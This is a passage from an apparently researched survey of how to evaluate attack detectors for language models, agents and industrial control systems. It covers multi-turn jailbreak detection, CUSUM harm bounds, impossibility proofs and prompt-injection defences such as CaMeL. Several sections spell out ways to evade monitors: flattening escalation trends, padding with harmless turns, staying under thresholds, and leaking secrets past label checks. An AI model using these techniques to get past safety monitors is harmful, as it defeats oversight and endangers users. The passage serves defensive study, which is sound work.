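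Jin had chosen those two limits using the same 44 conversations, so Jin ran a second test. The model wrote 55 new attacks and 45 harmless conversations, and Jin used 20 of each to set the limits. On the rest, a rule combining the trend with a recalibrated threshold for single messages caught all 35 attacks and flagged 2 of the 25 harmless conversations (8 per cent). With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as 90 per cent for detection and as high as 26 per cent for false positives.

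Much of the improvement may have come from the recalibration. Raising the single-message threshold from 1 to 1.2 alone reduced false positives from 65 to 15 per cent on the 20 harmless conversations used for calibration, without missing any more attacks. The original 73 per cent was therefore largely due to a badly placed threshold. The test cannot show how much the trend added, because 15 per cent of 20 conversations is three and 8 per cent of 25 is two, a difference of one conversation.

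There is other evidence that the order of messages matters. A survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, also titled *SoK*, compared escalating conversations with equally long ones that did not escalate. On all four models, the escalating conversations succeeded more often than a direct request, while the others succeeded about as often as one. An attacker who avoids a rising trend may therefore succeed less often. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the turns of each conversation, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. Some of that fall would be expected of any model trained on conversations in their normal order.

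Mishra and colleagues compared attacks with harmless conversations of the same length on matching topics. With thresholds set to catch 90 per cent of attacks, their weighted sum of three signals flagged 67 per cent of the harmless conversations, and a rule based on recent drift flagged 79 per cent. A small neural network that processed the signals in order flagged 0.8 per cent, though it was trained on conversations generated from the same templates as the test conversations.

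The weighted sum failed partly because one of its signals treated names and places as a sign that a user was collecting sensitive information. The harmless conversations about people concerned famous figures such as Marie Curie, and they contained more recognisable names than the attacks on invented private individuals. The signal was therefore higher for the harmless conversations, and adding up more of it makes the error larger. On conversations about people, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing.

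### Instructed to evade

Jin also asked the language model to write 43 attacks meant to get past the defence. Some escalated in very small steps, some alternated between advancing and retreating, and some paused for harmless conversation. The recalibrated system caught 42 of them. In the one it missed, the harmful request itself never scored above the threshold. Jin concludes that only an attack that never escalates can evade the system.

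The test is too weak to support that conclusion. The model wrote its scripts from a general description of how to evade the defence. It did not see its messages' scores, revise the ones that scored too high, or try again after a failure. An optimised attack, like those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, would do all three. Jin acknowledges that nobody formally optimised an attack against the trend rule, and that the study did not cover attackers who work out the threshold through repeated queries.

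The scripts were probably also poor tests of the trend rule. In an earlier set of nine scripts, the final messages scored 1.38 to 1.48 on average. Scores that high set off the single-message threshold regardless of the trend, so the test shows little about what would happen if an attacker could keep every message below 1.2.

Such an attacker could probably avoid the trend rule too. Scores of 0.95, 1.00, 1.10 and 1.15 rise by 0.07 per turn, which was enough to trigger Jin's original rule. If the attacker replaces only the first message with a harmless question that scores 1.15, the slope falls to 0.01 and the rule does not fire. The combined defence therefore depends mainly on whether a harmful request can score below the single-message threshold, as an ordinary stateless detector does.

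Jin tested that question separately, with an attacker who could see the scores. In each of four rounds, the attacker proposed five rewordings of a single request and kept the one with the lowest score. Only 1 of 40 attacks fell below the threshold, and the average score hardly changed, from 0.863 to 0.853. Either the detector responds to meaning rather than wording, as Jin believes, or the rewriter was weak, and twenty rewordings per attack are too few to tell which. Jin also did not check whether the rewritten requests or the evasive conversations would have obtained harmful answers from a model, so the experiments do not show how many of them met the harm condition.

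### How many events does detection need?

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, gives a quantitative counterpart to Corll's conclusion by calculating how many events a defender needs to see. The calculation was for malware, but the reasoning applies to any detector that marks events as ordinary or unusual and counts the unusual ones.

Suppose a share q of harmless events look unusual, and a larger share, q + Δ, of an attacker's events do. After N events, the attacker has produced on average NΔ more unusual events than a harmless user would. The harmless count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q)). To detect the attack reliably, the excess has to be some multiple z of this chance variation:

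NΔ ≥ z√(Nq(1 − q)).

Dividing both sides by √N and squaring gives the number of events needed:

N* = z²q(1 − q)/Δ².

The excess grows in proportion to N while the chance variation grows only with √N, so the attack eventually becomes detectable. But the number of events needed, N*, is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ quadruples it. If the gap is zero, no number of events is enough.

In Luo's tests, 2.7 per cent of harmless events and about 9 per cent of the attacker's events looked unusual. For a false-alarm probability of one in a million and a 90 per cent chance of detection, z is about 6 and N* is 240 events. If the attacker reduced the gap between the two rates from 6.3 percentage points to 1, detection would take about 9,600 events.

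The formula is too optimistic for numbers this small, because it assumes that the counts follow a bell curve and that an attacker's count varies no more than a harmless user's. An exact calculation with the same rates gives about 420 events. The inverse-square relationship still holds approximately, and it applies to summed scores as well as event counts for the same reason.

The formula has no term for time, so an attacker who sends one event a day instead of one a minute delays both detection and their own goal by the same factor. Spreading events out is therefore not enough to evade a test that keeps counting.

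This is true only if the detector can tell which events belong to the attacker. If it counts everything on a shared machine or account, a slower attack has more harmless events mixed in. Attackers can also add harmless events themselves. If only one event in ten belongs to the attack, the number of attack events needed for detection rises tenfold, from 240 to 2,400. Luo argues that adding harmless events helps attackers little, because the extra activity is itself noticeable. That may be true of malware on a quiet server, but nine harmless questions for every suspicious one would hardly stand out in a chat. Opening a new account also resets the count unless the defender can link the accounts.

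The detector must also carry evidence over from one period to the next. Many detectors examine fixed periods separately. One that looks at five minutes at a time needs all 240 events within five minutes, so an attacker who sends fewer than 0.8 events a second stays below the limit indefinitely. Luo proposes a test that accumulates evidence across the whole session while keeping the false-alarm rate under control, and predicts that it will work against slow attackers, but leaves that prediction for a later experiment to check.

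An attacker can evade even a detector that counts indefinitely and attributes each event to the right source in two ways. They can make their events look unusual no more often than harmless ones do, as the attacks in Corll's second experiment did by accident. They can also finish before enough evidence builds up. Accepting false alarms in 1 per cent of sessions would reduce Luo's figure of 240 events only to about 86, whereas the successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar studied took 3.3 turns on average. Counting weak signals is therefore better suited to agents that take hundreds of actions than to chatbots, where a detector has to get strong evidence from each of a handful of messages.

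## How much harm can an attacker do without crossing the threshold?

If an attacker keeps every score below the threshold, the detection rate is zero however much damage the attacker does. Engineers who protect industrial control systems, the computers that run water plants and power grids, have therefore begun to compare detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can do.

### An attacker who always evades

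A control system reads sensors, such as a water-level gauge, and sends commands to pumps and valves. Because water and electricity obey known physical laws, a detector can predict the next reading from earlier readings and commands. Its score is the residual, the gap between the predicted reading and the reported one. An attacker who has taken over the gauge can report false levels so that the tank overfills, but each false level must be close to the prediction or it will set off an alarm.

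Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied such attackers in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, using a room-sized experimental water-treatment plant. The plant controls pH by adding acid when the reading goes above 7.05 and stopping when it falls below 6.95. In one attack, a falsely high reading kept the acid pump running, and both a stateless test and a stateful CUSUM test detected it. In another, the pump stayed on after commands to switch off but reported that it was off, and only the stateful test detected the attack. The stateful test also detected several random attacks, so a ROC curve for these attacks would have shown a detection rate of 100 per cent.

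Urbina and colleagues assume the attacker knows the physical model, the test and the threshold. They object to ROC curves because the curves apply different thresholds to the same attacks, whereas this attacker designs a new attack to stay below each threshold. The detection rate would therefore be zero at every threshold, whether the detector is good or bad.

They replaced it with a measure of damage. In the notation of the first section, with π an attack policy and Π the set of policies allowed,

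Harm(t) = the maximum, over all π in Π that raise no alarm at threshold t, of the damage π does.

For the plant, the damage was how far the attacker could push a quantity such as the pH in a given time. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) review many versions of this measure, which they call an impact metric. Like Urbina and colleagues, they usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including the threshold.

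Urbina and colleagues also replaced the false-positive rate with the expected time between false alarms. A rate of 0.1 per cent means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector makes a decision every second, but about every six weeks if it decides every hour. The rate is even harder to interpret for stateful tests, because they can wait for more evidence before deciding.

Plotting damage against time between false alarms gives a curve with one point for each threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker do more damage. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

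### Why a running total limits the damage

Suppose an attacker controls a reading for N steps and wants to maximize the sum of the residuals. A stateless test with limit t allows every residual to be just under t, so the sum can approach Nt.

A CUSUM test with allowance d and threshold h adds r − d to its running total S after each residual r, and resets S to zero whenever it goes negative. The reset can only increase S. After N steps, S is therefore at least the sum of all the residuals minus Nd. If S has stayed below h, then

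r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N < Nd + h.

An attacker can get as close to this limit as they like by using up almost all of h at the first step and then adding d at every later one. With t = 1, d = 0.3 and h = 5, the limits are:

| Steps N | Stateless limit Nt | CUSUM limit Nd + h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 305 |

For attacks of up to seven steps, the stateless test is stricter because CUSUM lets the attacker use all of h at once. The attacker can use h only once, so it matters less as attacks get longer, and the comparison then depends mainly on how t compares with d. A defender who runs both tests gets the lower of the two limits, but also both sets of false alarms.

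The two tests may raise false alarms at different rates, so the table does not show which is better. A defender could also hold the stateless total to 35 over 100 steps by setting t to 0.35. But if the model's ordinary residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, that limit would flag about one harmless reading in four, compared with about one in 1,200 at t = 1. Under the same assumptions, the CUSUM test would go more than a million readings between false alarms on average, because an ordinary residual averages 0.24 in size, which is less than the allowance. CUSUM is therefore better in this example at both limiting harm and avoiding false alarms.

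*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares the stateless test with CUSUM properly, by first tuning both to the same false-alarm rate. It then calculates an upper limit on how far an undetected attacker could push the system's estimate of its own state from the truth. For a system with two sensors, the paper reports that this limit is at least twice as high for the stateless test as for CUSUM, but its figures give a ratio of 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and 2.1 at 1 per cent. The ratio would fall to 1 only if the stateless test flagged more than a third of harmless readings.

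Murguia and Ruths see another advantage in CUSUM. To use up h exactly, the attacker has to know the current running total, which the detector never transmits. But an attacker who doesn't know the total can still keep every residual just below d, and so gives up only the one-off h.

### Tests on water and power systems

Urbina and colleagues tested an attack on a water tank in the experimental plant. The plant closes the inlet when the gauge reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1. The attacker made the gauge reading rise more slowly than the real level. The tank overflowed if the real level was at least 0.3 metres above the reading by the time the gauge read 0.8.

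Undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water under the stateless test unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented a spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average is a rough estimate because the attack-free run lasted only eight hours, enough time for about three false alarms at that rate. It also means eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank, which might be too many for a plant with hundreds of signals to monitor.

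In the pH attack, better prediction slowed the attacker considerably. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. When the detector used a linear model of the process, an attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without being detected, although a linear model had caught all the earlier attacks. With the best non-linear model, it took more than five minutes. No model prevented it indefinitely, so the better one only gave the operators more time to notice.

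Urbina and colleagues also used recorded traffic from a large American water utility, and the stateful test again allowed less damage for the same time between false alarms. Predicting each signal from others that usually move with it reduced the damage further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the signals.

The stateless test allowed less damage in one case, a simulated power grid. It did so when the thresholds were too low for any operator to use, with false alarms every two or three seconds.

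In the same simulation, damage also depended on the controller, which tries to hold the grid's frequency at 60 hertz. With a simple controller, an attacker who had taken over an actuator could keep the frequency well away from that value. A controller that also reacted to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, and the attacker had to reduce the attack to nothing to stay undetected. The temporary disturbance could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin generators. A detection rate would not reflect the improvement, because the attacker was undetected with both controllers.

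### When the damage keeps growing

CUSUM's limit, Nd + h, still grows with N, so a patient attacker can add d at every step for as long as the attack lasts. How much damage this does depends on what the system does with old errors. Suppose a share a of the existing error remains after each step and the attacker adds 0.3:

new error = a × old error + 0.3.

If a = 0.9, the system corrects a tenth of the error at each step, and the error levels off at 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If a = 1, as with water that stays in a tank, the error grows by 0.3 at every step without limit. If a = 1.1, the system is unstable and magnifies its errors, so the error reaches about 350 after 50 steps.

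*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that accumulate errors. The attack's effect on the detector stays constant, while the damage can grow without limit as the attack goes on. Anand and colleagues note that an infinite value of the impact metric reveals a critical weakness, but an engineer can't use it to choose between controller settings. The engineer then has to add a constraint, such as a limit on the attack's duration or total strength.

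Even a strict limit on the sum of the residuals may not put a simple limit on the damage. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos simulated a weight on a spring with no sensor noise and a CUSUM allowance of zero, so the residuals could never add up to more than 10, however long the attack lasted. But the damage kept growing as they lengthened the attack to 550 steps, because the attack pushed the weight at its natural frequency.

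Earlier researchers had regarded a different attack, whose strength grows exponentially, as one of the most damaging. In this simulation its damage peaked at 60 steps, and for much longer attacks it did far less damage than the optimised ones, so testers who relied on it would have badly underestimated the risk. The most damaging attack Gualandi and colleagues found also produced sudden large residuals, which a stateless limit of 1 would have caught after 2.3 seconds. The same limit would have missed their other optimised attack, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

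All these calculations assume that the attacker must never set off an alarm. But an operator used to false alarms may ignore one, and if the detector reports only "alarm", the operator can't tell a residual slightly above the threshold from one a thousand times larger. Murguia and Ruths mention research on "hidden" attacks, which change the alarm rate so little that an operator can hardly tell an attacked system from a normal one. Anyone who reports the damage an attacker can do without an alarm therefore also needs to describe how operators respond to alarms.

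### Worst cases on networks and power grids

*NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026) defines the robustness of a detector for home internet gateways as its lowest detection probability over all attacks that meet three conditions. The attacker controls household devices and disguises the timing of their traffic. Each attack must send a minimum amount of data, keep its timing within a set distance of a normal device's, and add only a limited delay to the network. The minimum amount of data works as a simple harm condition, because it rules out an attacker who evades the detector by sending almost nothing.

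Bilal and colleagues did not calculate this minimum. They used one fixed program to generate attacks that met the conditions. NOS-Gate caught 20 of 21 attacks, and the best of the other detectors caught 18. The program did not search for the attacks that the detector scored lowest, so the true minimum could be much lower. The researchers also did not test an attacker who spreads traffic over many short connections, which could evade a detector that scores each connection separately.

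The false-positive rate in this test was 0.1 per cent. Because the detector scored each of 64 connections four times a second, that amounts to a false alarm about every four seconds. To avoid acting on each one, the gateway slows a connection down only if at least three of its last eight scores cross the threshold.

Bilal and colleagues also measured harm to the network. Slowing the connections flagged by NOS-Gate shortened the longest queueing delays by about 3 milliseconds on average. Slowing those flagged by two of the other detectors made these delays slightly longer. A measure of harm can therefore include damage done by the defence.

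Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, calculated a worst case. They wrote the equations of two model power grids as an optimisation problem and solved it for the undetected attack that pushed frequency and voltage furthest from normal. They did this for a fixed rule and four detectors trained on normal operation. All of these detectors limit how much a reading may change between reports.

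The learned detectors reduced the attacker's best result by 15.5 to 55.0 per cent compared with the fixed rule, and no attack could set off the relays that protect the grid when its frequency is too high. Undetected attacks remained possible in every case. Haider and colleagues set all four learned detectors to a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, but the fixed rule came from engineers' safety margins, so comparing the learned detectors with each other is fairer than comparing them with the fixed rule. Among the learned detectors, the remaining damage depended on how large a change each one allowed, not on the type of machine learning it used.

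Such results suggest designing detectors from the start to limit the damage an undetected attack can do. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) chooses the detector's settings to minimise this damage rather than to maximise detection.

### A cap on the harm itself

Money is one kind of harm that a software agent can do and a tester can easily count. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attacks that run up the bill of someone else's agent. The attacker controls a tool that the agent consults, such as a document search, and pads its replies with useless text. Many agents send the whole history back to the language model at every step, so the victim pays for the padding again and again. If each reply adds T tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), N calls to the model process

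N(N − 1)T/2

extra tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the extra cost. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested four checks that run before each new call. One detects sudden growth in the input's length, and the others cap the length itself, the number of calls and total spending. At the middle of three settings, the growth check lets an already long input grow by up to 10,000 tokens per call. An attacker who stays just under that limit for 20 calls can add almost 2 million tokens to the bill. The harm here grows faster than Nt because padding from earlier calls is billed again at every step.

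Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the checks against attackers who knew the limits by constructing six sequences that stayed below the growth check's threshold. One increased the input by 9,999 tokens at a time. Absolute caps stopped all six. The cap on calls stopped four, the cap on input length stopped the one with the 9,999-token steps, and the spending cap stopped one that made the model write long, expensive answers. The most expensive sequence reached $0.105, slightly above the spending cap of $0.10.

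The spending cap is also a threshold, but it measures the harm directly, so an attacker can stay below it only by spending less of the victim's money. The half-cent excess arose because the check runs between calls and cannot interrupt one in progress. An attacker can therefore spend at most the cap plus the cost of one call per session, however clever the attack, as long as the host counts the cost correctly. But the limit applies to each session separately, so an attacker who can affect 1,000 sessions can still cost the victim about $100.

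Absolute caps also stop legitimate tasks. At the middle setting, the cap on calls interrupted all 60 of the long, legitimate tasks that Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried. In a separate test of the spending cap alone, 9 of 24 tasks hit the cap, each after completing nine of its ten stages. An attacker can use up the budget to keep the agent from finishing.

### Does the method work for language models?

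Urbina and colleagues contrasted physical damage, which comes in degrees, with attacks on information systems, which mostly either succeed or fail. Many attacks on language models also either succeed or fail. Harm from a chatbot's answers has no agreed unit. An automatic judge may rate answers from 1 to 5, but two answers rated 2 are not as harmful as one rated 4, so adding the ratings up means little.

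Agents that act over many steps are a better fit, because testers can count what they do. Some possible stand-ins for harm are:

| Stand-in | What the tester counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Charges and payments before an alarm stops the agent | Ignores harm that has no price |
| Records exposed | Private records that reach the attacker | Treats all records as equally sensitive |
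| Task steps completed | Steps of a harmful task that the agent carries out | The last step may do all the harm |

In a hypothetical example, a customer-service agent can look up customers' records. A stateless rule allows at most 40 records per request, so an attacker who makes 500 requests in a day can get 20,000. A CUSUM rule with an allowance of 5 records per request and a threshold of 100 reduces this to 500 × 5 + 100 = 2,600. A cap of 400 records a day reduces it further, but still allows 12,000 over a month. To compare the rules fairly, the company would adjust them until they all interrupted ordinary staff equally often.

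These limits hold because the rules count records. If the same CUSUM rule added up a classifier's suspicion scores, it would limit only the total suspicion, and an attacker might get thousands of records through routine-looking requests. The tester would then have to search for the most damaging attack that raised no alarm, without equations like those Haider and colleagues had for the power grid.

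Where harm has no natural total, a tester can measure how close the attacker gets to causing it. Murguia, Shames and colleagues, in *Security metrics and synthesis of secure control systems*, propose calculating the distance between the states an undetected attacker can reach and the states that would endanger the system. For an agent, the tester could count the steps left before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database or sending a payment.

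The assumption that attackers must avoid every alarm also holds less well for chatbots than for power plants. A saboteur who sets off an alarm may lose access that took months to gain, while a chatbot user may lose only a free account. For such users, the tester should multiply all the harm done before the service shuts down an account by the number of accounts the attacker can open.

A limit on accumulated harm doesn't help when a single answer does all the damage. For each harmful goal, either some prompt gets the answer without raising an alarm or none does. The tester can still run a new attack at each threshold and measure the share of goals that the attacker achieves undetected within a stated budget, then plot that share against the time between false alarms.

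## Can any guarantee hold against every attacker?

A spending cap limits the cost even of attacks that nobody has thought of yet. No test can support a claim that broad. If 3,000 attacks drawn at random from some source all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attacks from that source would succeed. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who writes attacks unlike those from the source. A tester can't try every possible prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens.

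A proof considers everything an attacker may do, the whole set Π from the first section, instead of a list of attacks, and shows that none of it works. It protects a real system only if the system and its attackers fit the proof's assumptions. Other proofs show that no defence of a certain kind can succeed. They depend just as much on their assumptions, so the result may not apply to a defence that doesn't meet them.

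### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images is closely tied to classifying them correctly. Many researchers had thought detection would be easier. The proof concerns a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε of x.

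From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. It handles an image y, which an attacker may have altered, in two steps:

1. Run the detector on y. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects y, search all the images within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose the attacker made y by moving x at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must find something, because x is within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts x. It may find another image, w, but w and x are both within ε/2 of y, so w is within ε of x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier's answer is right.

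Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. This detector may also reject some unaltered images.

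Nobody could run the constructed classifier in practice, because searching all the images around y is intractable for a neural network. But building it takes no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. On one standard set of small colour photographs, training on adversarial examples gives 100 per cent accuracy on attacked versions of the training images. The difficulty is classifying new images, and nobody knows how to overcome it with more computation. If Tramèr is right, a claim to detect attacks at distance ε is as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2.

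### Fourteen claims checked

Tramèr used this equivalence to check 14 published detectors. For each one, Tramèr compared the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at ε/2 with the share of images on which the designers' results implied robustness at ε.

One detector mislabelled 5 per cent of ordinary photographs, wrongly flagged 20 per cent as attacks, and missed 19 per cent of attacks at distance 4. Even if these errors never overlapped, it would still be robust on 56 per cent of images. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was 10 per cent accurate against attacks at distance 2.

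Twelve of the 14 detectors failed the check, because their results implied a more robust classifier than the best available. The implied robustness exceeded the best classifier's by seven percentage points or less for three of them, and by at least 11 for the other nine. None of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered all attacks.

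Some had run adaptive tests that were evidently too weak. The designers of the detector in the example also reported good results on handwritten digits, against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace the image with one of another digit.

The check can show that a claim is implausible, but not that it is true. It also depends on the best classifier available at the time, so better classifiers would make some of the twelve claims less surprising.

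For a few defences, designers can prove that no change to a particular image, up to a given size, will defeat the defence. In Tramèr's comparison, one classifier had proofs for 39 per cent of colour photographs when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A detector had proofs for 37 per cent at 8/255, almost exactly what the equivalence predicts. These guarantees hold against every attacker who stays within the limit, but they cover little more than a third of the images and changes of up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

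The equivalence doesn't carry over easily to language models. Attackers can usually type anything they like, so there is no distance ε to halve. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also reports a later proof that, for some generative tasks, detecting an attack is strictly harder than correcting the output with extra computation.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on defences that rewrite every prompt before the model sees it. Let s(x) measure how harmful the model's response to prompt x would be. A prompt is safe if s(x) is below a threshold t and unsafe if s(x) is above t. The defence is a function D that turns x into D(x). Bhatt and colleagues showed that D cannot have all three of these properties:

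- **Continuity:** as prompts get closer and closer to some prompt z, their rewrites get closer and closer to D(z).
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** s(D(x)) < t for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that s is continuous too, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The argument has five steps:

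1. Take a series of prompts that D leaves unchanged and that approaches some prompt z. By continuity, their rewrites approach D(z). But the rewrites are the prompts themselves, which approach z, so D(z) = z.
2. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves unchanged every prompt that safe prompts approach.
3. Safe prompts must approach at least one prompt that isn't safe. If they didn't, nothing would join the safe prompts to the rest, because the continuity of s already prevents prompts that aren't safe from approaching a safe one. The space would then be in two pieces, contrary to the assumption.
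4. Call that prompt z. It isn't safe, so its score is at least t. Prompts scoring below t approach it, so its score can't be more than t. The score is therefore exactly t.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z, so the score is still t after the defence has acted, and D is not complete.

For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with s(x) = x and t = 0.5. D leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so if D is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

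Bhatt and colleagues extend the theorem to conversations by repeating the argument at each turn. The score and the defence may depend on everything said so far. If they meet the theorem's conditions at a given turn, some input at the threshold passes through unchanged. But the result treats each turn separately. It doesn't show that a conversation can lead from one such input to the next, or that these inputs add up to any harm, so it doesn't prove that slow escalation works.

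### What the trilemma leaves open

The proof checker Lean verified the theorems, so the open question is which defences they apply to. In the example with numbers, suppose D leaves every x up to 0.5 unchanged and maps any larger x to 1 − x. This defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only at 0.5, which is not above the threshold. If the defender sets t slightly below the level at which answers start to do harm, that failure does no harm. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing t so that behaviour at the threshold is benign.

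They also prove a stronger result, that some prompts stay above t if

G > ℓ(K + 1).

Here G is how steeply the score rises near z, K is the largest factor by which D stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance that D moves a prompt. In the example all three equal 1, so the condition fails. It can hold only when ℓ is much smaller than G, so the stronger result applies mainly to defences that move prompts in directions that hardly affect the harm.

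The paper's simulations fit this reading. Bhatt and colleagues measured scores for 82 kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 66 were above the threshold. A simulated defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the most useful direction left 68 unsafe, three of which the theorem had predicted. Other simulated defences, which were not continuous, moved each prompt a limited number of steps towards safety. They left 55 unsafe with one step and none with eight.

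A filter that refuses prompts is also discontinuous. It passes a prompt scoring 0.4999 unchanged and replaces one scoring 0.5 with a refusal, so a tiny change in the input causes a jump in the output. Bhatt and colleagues list classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences they have in mind, but their stated scope excludes hard classifiers and systems that reject inputs, which include most of the threshold-based defences described so far.

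Another difficulty is that the space of real prompts is not connected. Two different prompts differ by at least one character, so they cannot be arbitrarily close together. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the unchanged point z may then lie between real prompts, so nobody could type it.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. If D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must give two different prompts the same rewrite. D turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) unchanged, so both prompts have the rewrite D(u). This is hardly an obstacle to defence, since a filter can meet both conditions by replacing every harmful prompt with "Hello".

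The most important gap is that the trilemma doesn't account for errors in the score. In the theorem, s(x) is the true harm, so a filter that refused everything with a high score would stop every attack. Real detectors only estimate the harm, and attackers look for inputs where the estimate is wrong.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows a limit on what filters that reject prompts can guarantee. Assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum time to solve, it constructs a model and a way of disguising harmful prompts so that no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell them from ordinary ones, because only the model has time to undo the disguise. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that the models in use are like it, and it doesn't cover filters that take as long as the model.

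### Guarantees that don't use a score

A defender can also limit what an agent can do, whatever it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommends restricted agents instead.

CaMeL, introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this sort. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus*, it uses two language models. One plans the task and writes a program of tool calls, without reading any untrusted data directly. The other reads emails, files and web pages, but it cannot call tools and can only return values, such as a date or an amount. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and checks the labels before sensitive actions. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to email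 the user's bank balance to a stranger. The program contains no such step, and even if it did, the label on the balance should stop it from being sent to that address. Making the instruction look innocent doesn't help the attacker, because the system doesn't score how it looks.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. In one example, Alice's agent looks up her account number and then summarises an email. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the number. If a monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent opens the email, the attack fails even if the model obeys the instruction.

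The general theorem compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. If the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, an attacker can't learn anything from the real agent that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, an injected call can get through before it does.

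The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys. It covers only leaks, and excludes side channels, tools such as a search engine run by the attacker, and agents that choose each step as they go. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for integrity, which also requires the monitor to deny the injected requests once untrusted content may have influenced the agent.

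A sound design can still leak secrets through its software. Garby and colleagues found that a CaMeL program can set a variable to "true" and change it to "false" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the variable never gets a "secret" label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. They also found that a blocked action reveals one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Because CaMeL retries after a block, an attacker can repeat this to extract the whole secret. They then built a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels catch such hidden flows, apart from what an agent reveals by failing to finish.

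Some designs also leave part of the decision to a language model. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes those rules and can relax them after reading outside content. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests an attack on that model, with a small open model as the agent. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. But the test used one handwritten template, and disguising the harmful action as routine may have made the agent less likely to carry it out.

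### The price in usefulness

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, while using nearly three times as many tokens. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its label checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off.

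Open-ended tasks are harder still for an agent that plans in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of what it finds, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of a fixed attack |
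|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 38% |
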